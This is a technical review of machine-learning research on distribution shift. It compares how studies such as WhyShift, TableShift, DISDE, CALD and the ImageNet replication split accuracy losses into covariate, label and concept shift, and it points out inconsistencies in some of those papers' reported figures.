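Two settings combined both changes. If the effects of the two changes added up, test accuracy would fall by 0.30 points in the milder combination and 2.25 in the stronger one. It fell by 0.63 and 2.02. Both differences between the expected and actual falls are smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, so the experiment gives no clear evidence of an interaction. It did not combine unequal classes with noise at 0.15, where an interaction might have been easier to see.

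### When the effects do not add up

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined up to three shifts and trained over 100,000 models. In one dataset, the task is to name the shape in a simple drawing. The source might contain almost only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts (a spurious correlation between colour and shape). It might instead contain very few red objects, or no blue ones. The target always contains every combination equally often.

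Accuracy usually fell further as shifts were added, but spurious correlation was an exception. It reduced accuracy more on its own than the other two shifts did together, and adding another shift to it caused almost no further loss.

Researchers who know exactly what they changed still have no single correct decomposition to check a method against, unless they changed only one thing or the separate effects sum to the combined effect. Suppose that a spurious correlation alone lowers accuracy by 30 points, missing colours alone lower it by 10, and both together lower it by 30. Missing colours then account for 10 points of the loss if that change is counted first, none if it is counted second, and 5 on average over the two orders.

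None of these three shifts has to involve concept shift in the strict sense. Every drawing shows its shape, so $p(y\mid x)$ can be the same in source and target. But a network may rely mostly on colour, and the relationship between colour and shape changes. If $x$ is the colour alone, the change in this spurious correlation is a concept shift.

### Whether each measure responds to its own cause

In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda tested whether ten measures could distinguish concept shift from covariate shift. The test used 202 dataset pairs, each with covariate shift, concept shift, both or neither. For the real datasets, Oda produced covariate shift by biased sampling and concept shift by reassigning the labels in one region of the inputs.

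The information measure $I(y;t\mid x)$, described earlier, gave every pair of datasets with only concept shift a higher score than every pair with only covariate shift. A common alternative, training a model on each dataset and testing it on the other, did worse because a model makes more errors far from its training data even if the labelling is the same. As Oda moved two sets of inputs apart without changing the labelling, the score from this alternative rose from 0.001 to 0.346.

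Oda also varied both shifts together over a grid, and each of the two information terms responded to its own shift. But with equal samples, the terms can't sum to more than one bit. When covariate shift is severe, the concept term must therefore be small even if there is a large concept shift, so a value near zero is inconclusive.

The choice of estimator also mattered. With 6,000 examples per side and only two informative features, a version based on nearest neighbours became unreliable at 64 features, while one based on random forests still worked perfectly at 128. In another test, where the two sets of inputs differed only in their spread, linear classifiers could not represent the difference and produced a false signal of concept shift, but more flexible classifiers did not.

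A measure of shift can respond to the right cause and still be a poor predictor of accuracy. In a simulation by Chen and Xia, both the true labelling rule and the model were logistic regressions. Moving the inputs in a random direction had little effect on test error, because the model had learned a rule that also worked for the new inputs.

*TRACE* (2026), which attributes a change in error partly to the data and partly to retraining, applied increasingly severe geometric shifts to two simple datasets. The rank correlation between its score and the change in error was above 0.98 when the classes were round clusters, and lower but still above 0.75 when they were interlocking crescents. Its term for the data grew with the severity of the shift, as it should. Rank correlation measures only whether the scores are in the right order, so these results don't show that any term has the right size.

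*Who experiences large model decay and why?* describes two simulations in which the loss of accuracy caused by the shift is known. In one, one variable's effect on the outcome weakened sharply and another's weakened slightly, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points. In the other, the input distribution changed, and accuracy fell by 5.4 points. The paper's method identified the right type of shift and the right variable both times. In the second simulation, three simpler tests also flagged a variable that had shifted but affected neither the outcome nor the model.

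Detection was harder when the shift affected only people with extreme values of one variable. With 8,000 examples from each side, the method detected a covariate shift 94% of the time but a concept shift only 56% of the time. Failure to detect a concept shift is therefore weak evidence that there is none, even in a simulation that meets the method's assumptions. The method also identified the affected subgroup imperfectly.

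### From constructed shifts to real ones

Researchers can use a constructed shift to show that a method fails or that it finds a cause they introduced. Success is weaker evidence when the shift is built to follow the method's own assumptions, as in some of the simulations for HDPD and SGShift. Researchers also control only the attributes they have recorded. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who builds a correlation between age and gender into a set of face photographs can't ensure that skin tone stays balanced.

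Performance on constructed shifts may not carry over to natural ones. Jeon and colleagues tested seven vision-language models from 2021 to 2024 without further training. The models averaged 82% on the constructed shifts, about the same as a small pretrained network fitted to the source data. On wildlife, satellite and tumour images with natural shifts, they averaged 32%, compared with 62% for the small network.

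These experiments also can't show which causes are common in practice. Cai and colleagues chose to make two of the three census shifts covariate shifts, and Oda chose how many of the 202 pairs would contain concept shift. Finding out how often $p(y\mid x)$ changes between real states, hospitals or years requires data in which nobody arranged the shift.

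## Natural shifts in tabular data

Tabular data have one row per case, such as a person or a taxi ride, and one column per input, such as age or distance. In 2023 two research groups published benchmarks of natural shifts in such data, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One group attributed most accuracy losses to concept shift. The other found larger losses where class frequencies had changed more, and no clear relationship with concept shift.

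### Losses between states, cities and years

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built the testbed WhyShift from five datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey and are used to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, has recently moved house, or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict the severity of road accidents and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes. In most settings the source is one state or city and the targets are the others, but one compares different years in New York.

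The study covers 22 kinds of model and over 86,000 configurations. Liu and colleagues divided the losses using DISDE, which compares source and target labelling on inputs common to both. They applied it to the best configuration of XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees.

They found that concept shift caused most of the loss in most pairs of source and target. Among the 169 pairs that lost more than 8 points, they put the share that lost them mainly to concept shift at 80% in their introduction but 87.2% in their results section. They also report in the results section that concept shift accounted for more than 60% of the loss in 70.2% of the pairs.

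The number 169 may explain the confusion. The three survey tasks have 50 targets each, the accident data have 13, and the taxi data and the comparison over time have 3 each, for a total of 169. The number therefore seems to include every natural pair, even those that lost less than 8 points, such as New York between 2010 and 2017, which lost 6.4. No whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%, but 41 out of 47 does, and 33 out of 47 gives 70.2%. Perhaps 80% describes all the pairs and 87.2% only those with large losses, but this is a guess from the arithmetic.

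*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has since extended the study, most recently in August 2025, to 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Its abstract again describes concept shift as the most common kind but gives no percentage, so it does not resolve the discrepancy.

Neither figure shows how common concept shift is in tabular data generally, because 150 of the 169 pairs come from three survey questions, each with a single source state. If labelling in California is unusual, that affects 50 comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tables because important variables are missing. Their income data have nine columns, which leave out much of what determines a person's pay.

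### Seven pairs compared

Liu and colleagues examined seven pairs in detail. The percentages in the table are theirs, and multiplying them by the total loss gives the parts in points. The last column shows how well a straight line fits the source and target accuracies of all the configurations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source and target | Prediction | Loss | Concept part | Covariate part | Fit ($R^2$) |
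|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 9.2 (89%) | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moving house | 8.3 | 6.8 (82%) | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride time | 16.1 | 16.1 (100%) | 0 | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public insurance | 16.5 | 10.2 (62%) | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Accident severity | 21.6 | 13.0 (60%) | 8.6 | 0.04 |
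| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public insurance | 6.4 | 0.8 (13%) | 5.6 | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians | Income | 11.2 | 0 (0%) | 11.2 | 0.84 |

The last pair is artificial. Liu and colleagues found prominent covariate shift only in the comparison over time, so they created a stronger covariate shift by oversampling young people in the source and older people in the target. Everyone in both samples lives in California, and DISDE detected no concept shift.

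The covariate part can be large even when the concept share is also large. Between Nebraska and Louisiana, covariate shift accounted for 6.3 points of the loss, more than in New York, where it was the main cause. DISDE can also understate concept shift, because it counts changed labels on inputs that are rare in the source as part of a covariate term.

In a test that does not depend on DISDE, Liu and colleagues compared the source model's error on the target with the lowest error a model of the same kind could reach there. If the source model is wrong 30% of the time and the best model 20%, the source model's "relative regret" is 50%. This regret was small in five comparisons between demographic groups that researchers often use as benchmarks, such as white men and non-white women. A rule learned from one of these groups works nearly as well as possible for the other, as expected under covariate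 shift. But a small regret does not rule out concept shift, because labels can become noisier without changing the best rule.

### Why source accuracy becomes a poor guide

Under pure covariate shift, each model's accuracy conditional on the input stays fixed, so a model that is more accurate on every kind of input is more accurate on both the source and the target. Source and target accuracies need not fall on a perfect line across models, because one model may do better on inputs common in the source and another on inputs common in the target.

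Concept shift adds a term that has nothing to do with how well a model learned the source's labelling. With two classes, let $\Delta(x)=q(1\mid x)-p(1\mid x)$ be the change in the probability of class 1. Let $s_f(x)$ be 1 where model $f$ predicts class 1 and −1 where it predicts the other class. If $A_M(f)$ is the model's accuracy on target inputs with source labelling, then

$$A_Q(f)=A_M(f)+\int q(x)\,s_f(x)\,\Delta(x)\,dx.$$

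Suppose one occupation makes up 20% of workers in both the source and the target. In the source, 70% of these workers have high incomes, but in the target only 30% do. Two models each classify 80% of the other workers correctly in both places. For workers in this occupation, the first model always predicts a high income and the second always predicts a low one. The first model is more accurate in the source, at 78% versus 70%, and the second is more accurate in the target by the same figures.

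The seven pairs fit this explanation only roughly. The two with little concept shift have the best fits, but among the other five, a larger concept share does not go with a worse fit. Bogotá has the best fit of the five with a concept share of 100%, and Oregon has the worst with 60%. The concept part measures only the average effect on one model. How well source accuracy predicts target accuracy also depends on where the models disagree and how much they differ in quality.

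### A missing variable in Puerto Rico

To see where the relationship between inputs and labels differed between California and Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues fitted one model to each, weighting both samples towards shared inputs. They then used a small decision tree to find the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were mainly college graduates who worked long hours in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

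Such jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues added a column for English proficiency from the survey. The loss fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Accuracy in California hardly changed, at 81.4% before and 81.5% after, so the improvement did not come from a better model overall. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a missing variable than the education experiment of Cai and colleagues, where the new column may have improved accuracy everywhere.

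This result still doesn't show that language skills cause the difference in incomes. Limited English is much more common in Puerto Rico than in California, so the language column may partly indicate where someone lives. When Liu and colleagues added the column to the comparison between California and South Dakota, they saw no significant improvement.

They also tried collecting labels from the target. Adding 250 people from the group with the largest disagreement raised accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 people chosen at random. They call these results preliminary.

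### Nebraska to Louisiana with a second method

Singh and colleagues applied HDPD, their hierarchical decomposition, to the same public insurance task. They trained a neural network on 3,000 people in Nebraska and used it on 6,000 in Louisiana, where accuracy fell from 84% to 66%. The baseline variables were age, sex and race, and another 31 covered topics such as health, work and education. HDPD attributed most of the 18-point loss to a change in how outcomes depended on these variables. Annual income explained far more of that change than any other variable, and the ranking of the rest was unclear.

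Singh and colleagues suggest differences in the cost of living as a reason. Different eligibility rules are another possible reason. Louisiana extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more adults in 2016, and Nebraska did so in 2020. In survey years between those dates, people with the same low income could have had different chances of public insurance in the two states.

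DISDE and HDPD both attribute the loss mainly to concept shift, though they used different models, different sets of columns and different input distributions for comparing the labels. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of XGBoost or from DISDE's choice of shared inputs. HDPD also does not always give this result, since it attributed the loss in a hospital dataset mainly to covariate shift.

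The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies. Both analyses use the American Community Survey, so any variable missing from the survey, or any difference in how people answer it, affects both. Two methods can also agree by chance when one answer is very common. If each method labeled a random 80% of pairs "mainly concept shift", they would agree on about 68% of pairs. It would be stronger evidence if, across many pairs, both methods attributed similar numbers of accuracy points to each type of shift. Agreement about Louisiana also does not show how often concept shift dominates elsewhere.

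### What TableShift measured

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy, and tested 19 methods on them. They measured label shift as the squared difference in class frequency between source and target. Across tasks and models, this measure had a correlation of about 0.7 with the size of the accuracy loss. Its square root, in percentage points, is shown here with the loss of a tuned tree model.

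| Task | What separates source from target | Change in class frequency | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 41 | 14.5 |
| Repaying home equity credit | A credit risk score | 31 | 22.6 |
| Correct answers on a tutoring platform | School | 26 | 34.5 |
| Low college completion rate | Type of institution | 18 | 11.2 |
| Diabetes | Race | 18 | 4.5 |
| The other ten tasks | Various | 2 to 8 | 1.3 to 6.3 |

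Accuracy fell by an average of 17.4 points on the five tasks with the largest changes in class frequency, and by an average of 3.9 points on the other ten. Methods for making models robust to label shift did not remove the losses, and often lowered accuracy on both source and target data.

Gardner and colleagues also report that source accuracy and label shift together explain 99% of the variance in target accuracy. This is surprising because the tasks scatter so much. The public insurance task had a larger label shift than the tutoring task but less than half the accuracy loss. One possible explanation is that the regression had no intercept, in which case $R^2$ usually measures variation around zero instead of around the mean. Simply predicting that target accuracy equals source accuracy would then give an $R^2$ above 0.95.

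They found no clear relationship between accuracy loss and their measures of covariate and concept shift, which they describe as approximate and exploratory. The concept measure has a more basic problem, which is that it is a second measure of how much the inputs changed. It feeds source and target inputs through a network trained on the source and compares the network's internal activations. It doesn't use target labels, so reversing all of them would leave the measure unchanged.

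Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the covariate and concept measures, and suggest that covariate shift may cause most of the accuracy loss that source accuracy and label shift don't explain. But the correlation depends on two intensive-care tasks, for which both measures are above 40 billion. On the other 13 tasks, the covariate measure never exceeds 44,000. Without those two, the correlation is about −0.1, although the rank correlation is still about 0.75. These measures therefore provide no evidence against concept shift.

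### Conflict or a different factorisation

WhyShift divides losses using the factorisation $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, while label shift is defined using the other factorisation, $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. WhyShift's finding and a finding of label shift can therefore describe the same losses.

In TableShift's task on childhood lead exposure, models predict from a questionnaire whether a child has too much lead in the blood. The source data cover children from better-off households, and the target data cover children from poorer ones. All 12 models that Gardner and colleagues tried had an accuracy of 97.1% in the source and 92.0% in the target. A model that predicted "not elevated" for every child would have the same accuracies, since the loss of 5.1 points matches the rise in the share of children with high levels.

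A model that always makes the same prediction has a recall of 100% in one class and 0% in the other, whatever the population. In the first factorisation, all 5.1 points are therefore label shift. In the second, some of the loss is covariate shift if poorer families more often give answers that signal a risk. The rest is concept shift, which arises if children in poorer households have a higher risk than other children whose families give the same answers. If the two groups' answers had the same distribution, the entire loss would be concept shift, but TableShift's label measure would not change.

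In the credit task, a large label shift can also be a covariate shift. Gardner and colleagues split the applicants by a risk score from another company, a column in the dataset. If the model receives that score as an input, the split changes only $p(x)$. Class frequencies still move by 31 points, because riskier applicants default more often. Without the score as an input, the same split can also produce concept shift.

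So the two benchmarks are consistent on this point. TableShift shows that losses tend to be larger where class frequencies change more, but class frequencies can change under any of the three kinds of shift. Running DISDE twice on the same pairs, once with the inputs and once with the label in their place, would be a direct test.

Label shift can't account for all of the accuracy loss on the tutoring platform, even when the joint distribution is factored into class frequencies and features given the class, because it can lower accuracy by at most the change in class frequency. Class frequencies changed by 26 points but accuracy fell by 34.5, so more than 8 points must come from changes within the classes.

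Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy, but this pools all the tasks, and an easy task tends to be easy in both source and target. WhyShift compares models within one source-target pair, so the two benchmarks' results can seem to conflict on whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy. Within TableShift's credit task, several models tied for the highest source accuracy, 74.5%, but scored only 43.1% in the target, while CatBoost, another tree method, scored 72.7% and 58.2%. The source test set has only 278 people, so the difference in source accuracy could be chance, but the difference in target accuracy is far too large to be.

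Neither benchmark is a random sample of natural shifts. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a significant loss of accuracy, and where several splits were plausible, they often chose the one with the largest loss. In the sepsis prediction task, splitting by hospital caused no loss in their tuned baseline models, so they split by length of stay instead.

### Tabular foundation models

Since 2023, tabular foundation models have become serious rivals to tree methods. Researchers train such a model once, often on millions of synthetic tables. A user then gives it labelled examples and new inputs, and it predicts the missing labels without further training. The labelled examples still come from the source, so the model has no direct information about whether labels depend on inputs differently in the target.

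*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, TabPFN v2, on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. XGBoost was more accurate on both the concept-shift and the covariate-shift datasets, but by less on the covariate-shift ones. The paper concludes that TabPFN v2 has limited robustness to concept shift. However, the two groups contain different datasets, so TabPFN v2 may have done worse on one group for other reasons, such as table size. Separating these explanations would require comparing how much accuracy each model lost between source and target.

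In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models, including TabPFN v2 and three later versions of it, on three TableShift tasks. All nine performed worse out of distribution. Their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The losses were largest for childhood lead exposure, intermediate for home equity credit and smallest for voter turnout.

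AUC compares one member of each class, so it does not depend on how common the classes are, and a pure label shift cannot change it. Loza and colleagues describe the credit task as label shift, but AUC drops on that task, and apart from sampling error the drop must come from a change in $p(x\mid y)$. On the lead task, AUC also shows that the ranking got worse, which accuracy cannot show for a model that always gives the same answer.

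In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ask whether unlabelled target inputs can show that a shift is harmful. Their method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on new inputs while staying correct on labelled source examples. These two aims conflict when the new inputs resemble the source, so CALD raises an alarm when the conflict is unusually weak.

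CALD was tested with two foundation models, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2. Seven of the 14 datasets are ordinary tables, and the rest are numerical representations of images or text. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which happened on only two of the seven tables. On the first, a forest-cover dataset, accuracy fell by 83.5 points and CALD always raised an alarm. On the second, a heart disease dataset, accuracy fell by 15.6 points and CALD raised an alarm 71% of the time.

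False alarms were common on some of the other five tables. On a hospital readmission dataset, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, yet CALD raised an alarm at least 92% of the time with either model. On census income data, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points, it raised an alarm 2% of the time with TabPFN and 58% with TabICL. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because Nguyen and colleagues used shifted data to help choose the learning rate for each dataset.

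The CALD paper proves that a monitor of this kind cannot track accuracy loss perfectly, because it responds to any shift in the inputs, while accuracy depends on whether they shift towards cases the model gets wrong. It also places concept shift and pure label shift outside the method's scope. If concept shift causes most large accuracy losses in tabular data, as WhyShift suggests, CALD could fail to flag many of them when the inputs look familiar.

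## Natural shifts in image data

Two people in a census table can have the same age, job and education, so an analyst can compare the labels of identical rows in the source and target data. This is rarely possible with photographs. If one hospital's scanner gives every image a faint blue tint, a pathologist would hardly notice it, but a domain classifier could use it to tell where every image came from. The source and target then share no inputs on which to compare labels. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that DISDE, their decomposition over shared inputs, is not valid in this case.

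Analysts therefore usually replace the image $x$ with its features $\phi(x)$, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from it, often in the last layer before the prediction. If the network ignores the tint, source and target overlap again. The price is that the labelling of features can change even if $p(y\mid x)$ is the same for every image, because

$$q(y\mid\phi)=\int p(y\mid x)\,q(x\mid\phi)\,dx,$$

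and the target can have a different mix of images behind the same features. This is the problem of unrecorded variables again, except that the network's training now determines which variables go missing. As with DataShifts, the split therefore depends on the network.

### Satellite images under two kinds of training

Cai and colleagues show this with a task from FMoW-WILDS, a satellite image dataset. The model has to recognise how people use the land or building in each image. The source images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, and the two sets also differ in their mix of world regions.

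They compared a network trained only on labelled source images with one given domain-adversarial training, which also uses unlabelled target images. This method adds a second classifier, trained to distinguish source features from target features, and adjusts the network until that classifier does badly. The idea is that removing the shift in the features also removes the accuracy loss it causes.

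Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to each network's own features. The parts of the accuracy loss are in percentage points, with standard errors of 0.4 for the concept part and about 0.15 for the others.

| Part of the loss | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feature shift, source to shared | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Concept shift, given the features | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Feature shift, shared to target | 4.62 | 1.49 |
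| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

Under ordinary training, feature shift accounted for the whole accuracy loss. Domain-adversarial training reduced the loss due to feature shift from 7.4 points to 1.7, as intended, but the loss due to concept shift rose by almost as much, and the network was no more accurate on the target data.

For example, suppose a network classifies 90% of familiar images correctly but only 60% of images of a new kind, which make up half of the target and none of the source. Accuracy falls from 90% on the source to 75% on the target. Ordinary training may give the new images features that no source image has. If it does, DISDE attributes the whole 15-point drop to feature shift, because the additional errors occur on those features.

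Domain-adversarial training gives the new images the same features as familiar ones. But it uses no target labels, so it may place a new image among familiar images of the wrong class. If it spreads the new images evenly over the familiar features and the classifier still gets 60% of them right, accuracy at every feature value is 90% in the source and 75% in the target. The whole 15-point loss now counts as concept shift, although the classifier makes as many mistakes as before.

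Matching the feature distributions of source and target can even lower accuracy on the target if the class frequencies differ. Suppose half of the source images show crop fields and half show solar farms, and a network recognises both perfectly. Only 20% of the target images show crop fields. To match the distributions, the network has to assign crop-field features to half of the target images, so it misclassifies at least 30% of all target images.

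The comparison is more useful for diagnosing the adversarial network, which seems to have merged images that it should have kept apart, than for determining whether the correct labels for satellite images changed after 2013. The 5.29 points are not evidence that the labels changed, and the concept part of about zero under ordinary training does not show that they stayed the same, because DISDE counts changed labels on rare features as feature shift.

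### Tissue images from five hospitals

Zhang and colleagues avoided the dependence on training by using fixed features. They used Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, in which the task is to predict whether the centre of an image contains tumour. They computed the features of every image with ResNet-18, a network trained on ordinary photographs. They then fitted a linear classifier for each hospital, applied it to the other four, and used their Shapley method to divide each change in accuracy. Covariate shift accounted for most of the loss.

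The split no longer depends on how each classifier learned its features, but it still depends on the choice of ResNet-18. It also requires overlap. To estimate how the labelling changed, Zhang and colleagues train one classifier to guess the hospital from the features and another to guess it from the features and the label. Let $t$ be 1 for the target hospital and 0 for the source. With equal numbers of images or not,

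$$\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}=\frac{\Pr(t=1\mid x,y)}{\Pr(t=0\mid x,y)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(t=0\mid x)}{\Pr(t=1\mid x)},$$

where $x$ now stands for the features. If the features alone reveal the hospital, the label adds nothing to the guess. The two fractions then tend to cancel, every weight is close to 1, and changing the labelling first appears to have no effect, whatever really happened to the labels. Poor overlap can therefore make concept shift look small.

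Overlap is probably poor for some of these hospitals. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested how well a simple logistic classifier could separate images from different Camelyon17 hospitals. Its AUC was about twice the baseline for images from the same hospitals. That baseline should be near 0.5, so the separation was almost perfect. They used features from a different network, and features from ResNet-18 may overlap more.

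Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which adaptation methods improved accuracy on this dataset without using target labels. These results support their conclusion better than the split does. Such methods cannot learn a new labelling rule, so if they help, the old rule must still work for many of the target images.

### Two large shifts, one large loss

Guan and Zhou's main experiment separates the size of a shift from the harm it does. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts, without further training. The model compares each image with two descriptions, one of tumour tissue and one of normal tissue, and turns the similarities into probabilities.

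Three of the hospitals share a type of scanner, so Guan and Zhou pooled them as the reference. The other two each use a different scanner. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two hospitals, and divided each batch's distance from the reference by the typical distance for batches from the reference hospitals.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two general distances (MMD and Wasserstein) | about 25 times baseline | about 25 times baseline |
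| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times baseline | about 270 times baseline |
| Change in AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

By one measure, images from hospital 5 differed from the reference images twice as much as those from hospital 4 did, yet the model ranked them slightly better than the reference images. It did far worse on images from hospital 4. Half of the images at every hospital contain tumours, so a change in class frequencies cannot explain these results. This kind of measure includes every change in appearance, even changes that make tumours easier to recognise.

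The model's own probabilities were a better warning sign, moving towards 50% at hospital 4 and away from it at hospital 5. But this compares only two hospitals, and the 20 batches from each mostly repeat the same result. A model can also be confident and wrong, especially if the labels have changed. The results are reported as AUC, so they do not show how many points of accuracy hospital 4 lost. They also do not divide its loss between covariate and concept shift.

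### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Image classifiers can lose accuracy even when researchers try hard to prevent a shift. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to compare classifiers, usually on 1,000 classes. Its makers collected candidate images from search engines and the photo site Flickr, showed them to paid online annotators, and kept those that a convincing majority picked as examples of the class.

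Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated this procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* with new photographs from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. At least ten annotators saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who picked it as an example of its class, a rough measure of how clearly it shows that class. For each class, Recht and colleagues estimated the distribution of these frequencies among the original test images and drew ten new images to match it.

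Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images, and most dropped by 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain about one point of the drop. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test images went with 1.1 points on the new ones. This is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning models to the original images inflated the old scores, because the newest models should then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues note that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

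They concluded that the two sets differed in some way. They also built two more sets from the same candidate images to show how sensitive accuracy is to which images are chosen.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same distribution as the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
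| The ten most often picked in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average frequency of 0.71. The matched set should have been slightly easier than the original by this measure, but accuracy on it was 12 points lower.

### How a noisy match made the new images harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the discrepancy to the small number of annotators. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often annotators in general would pick an image. The estimate is right on average, but matching two datasets on it introduces a bias.

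Suppose that annotators pick a clear image 90% of the time and an unclear one 60% of the time. The original set is 90% clear, because its makers had already filtered it, while the new candidates are only 30% clear. Now look at the images that get exactly eight votes out of ten:

- Of 1,000 original images, about 186 get eight votes, and 174 of these are clear.
- Of 1,000 new candidates, about 143 get eight votes, and only 58 of these are clear.

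An original image with eight votes is usually a clear image that got fewer votes than expected by chance, while a new candidate with eight votes is more often an unclear image that got more than expected. If the researchers match the two sets at every number of votes, 67% of the images in the new set are clear, compared with 90% in the original. The accuracy of a classifier that is right on 80% of clear images and 50% of unclear ones then falls from 77% to 70%, although the votes have the same distribution in both sets.

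A decomposition that relies on a noisy variable can therefore attribute the loss to the wrong kind of shift. An analyst who used the votes as the input would find no covariate shift and lower accuracy at every number of votes. They would attribute all seven points to concept shift, even though all seven are covariate shift when the input is the true selection frequency.

More annotators reduce the bias but never remove it completely. Engstrom and colleagues show that, in a simplified model with $n$ annotators, a share $n/(n+c)$ of the matched set has the intended distribution and the rest looks like the unfiltered candidates. The value of $c$ depends on how much the candidates' true frequencies vary. If $c$ is 4, the share that looks unfiltered is 29% with ten annotators and 9% with forty.

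Engstrom and colleagues then showed both sets to 40 new annotators per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognise after all. They estimated what accuracy on the new set would be if its frequencies really matched the original's:

| Estimate | Accuracy drop left to explain |
|---|---:|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
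| Reweighting by the new frequencies | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard bias correction (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points |

The first and last figures have margins of 1.0 and 1.5 points. The last figure depends on the form of the model, but under all three corrections at least half of the drop comes from the mismatch in selection frequency.

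The new annotators had higher pay and stricter entry requirements, and they picked more images from both sets, but they could not tell which set an image came from. The evidence for the bias also does not come only from these annotators, since Engstrom and colleagues found it in the data that Recht and colleagues had collected. When they repeated the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

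The correction changes how the drop is explained, but the new images are still harder, and anyone who used these classifiers on similar photographs would still lose the full 11.7 points. About 8 of those points are covariate shift if selection frequency is treated as the only input. The remaining 3.6 could come from any other difference between the sets, or from tuning the classifiers to the old test images.

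### Are the new images harder for people too?

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs et al., 2020), written by the four replication researchers and two colleagues, first addresses the problem that many photographs have more than one correct label. A picture of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mug, but ImageNet accepts only one answer. The team reviewed 40,683 old and new images and recorded which of the labels predicted by models were correct. Five of the researchers then trained themselves to recognise the 1,000 classes and labelled 1,000 images from each set.

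Each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than one point, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. Shankar and colleagues conclude that small shifts are a real problem for neural networks, since people show that equal accuracy on both sets is possible. With 1,000 images per set, each person's difference has a margin of error of about two points, which is too small to hide a loss as large as the models'.

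This is compatible with the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found. Casual annotators may hesitate over an image that a trained person can identify, and a classifier may fail on the same image. The figures of 5 to 8 points and 3.6 points also measure different things. The 3.6-point figure is for a new set reweighted to be as clear as the old one, whereas the 5 to 8 points come from Shankar and colleagues, who changed which answers count as correct.

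Multiple labels may explain more of the drop than their study suggests. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) report that about 48% of the new images have several valid labels, compared with 16% of the original ones. If each of these images had two valid labels and one were picked at random as the correct answer, a model that always gave a valid label would score 76% on the new set and 92% on the old one. Across the 315 models they tested, the drop ranged from 6 to 14 points with one accepted label. With all valid labels accepted, it ranged from 0 to 11 points and was below one point for 78 models.

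The gap between 48% and 16% is probably too large, because the labels for the two sets come from different projects with different procedures. Anzaku and colleagues also cite figures of 34.4% and 30.0% from Shankar and colleagues, who used one procedure for both sets. If annotators listed more labels per image for the new set, models would have had more ways to be right on it, and the drop would look smaller than it is.

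### How rare is concept shift in images?

People label photographs by looking at them, so an image contains nearly everything its label depends on, whereas tables often lack important variables. This is a good reason to expect less concept shift in images, but a label also depends on the rule annotators follow when they choose it, which the image does not contain.

ImageNet labels one photograph "picket fence", although a groom and a gown fill the foreground. Another labeling rule would give the same image a different label. When Shankar and colleagues accepted every correct label instead of only ImageNet's, the accuracy of 72 models on the original images rose by a median of 8.9 points. The images and predictions did not change, so the whole gain came from counting more labels as correct. This gain is nearly as large as the accuracy drop in the replication.

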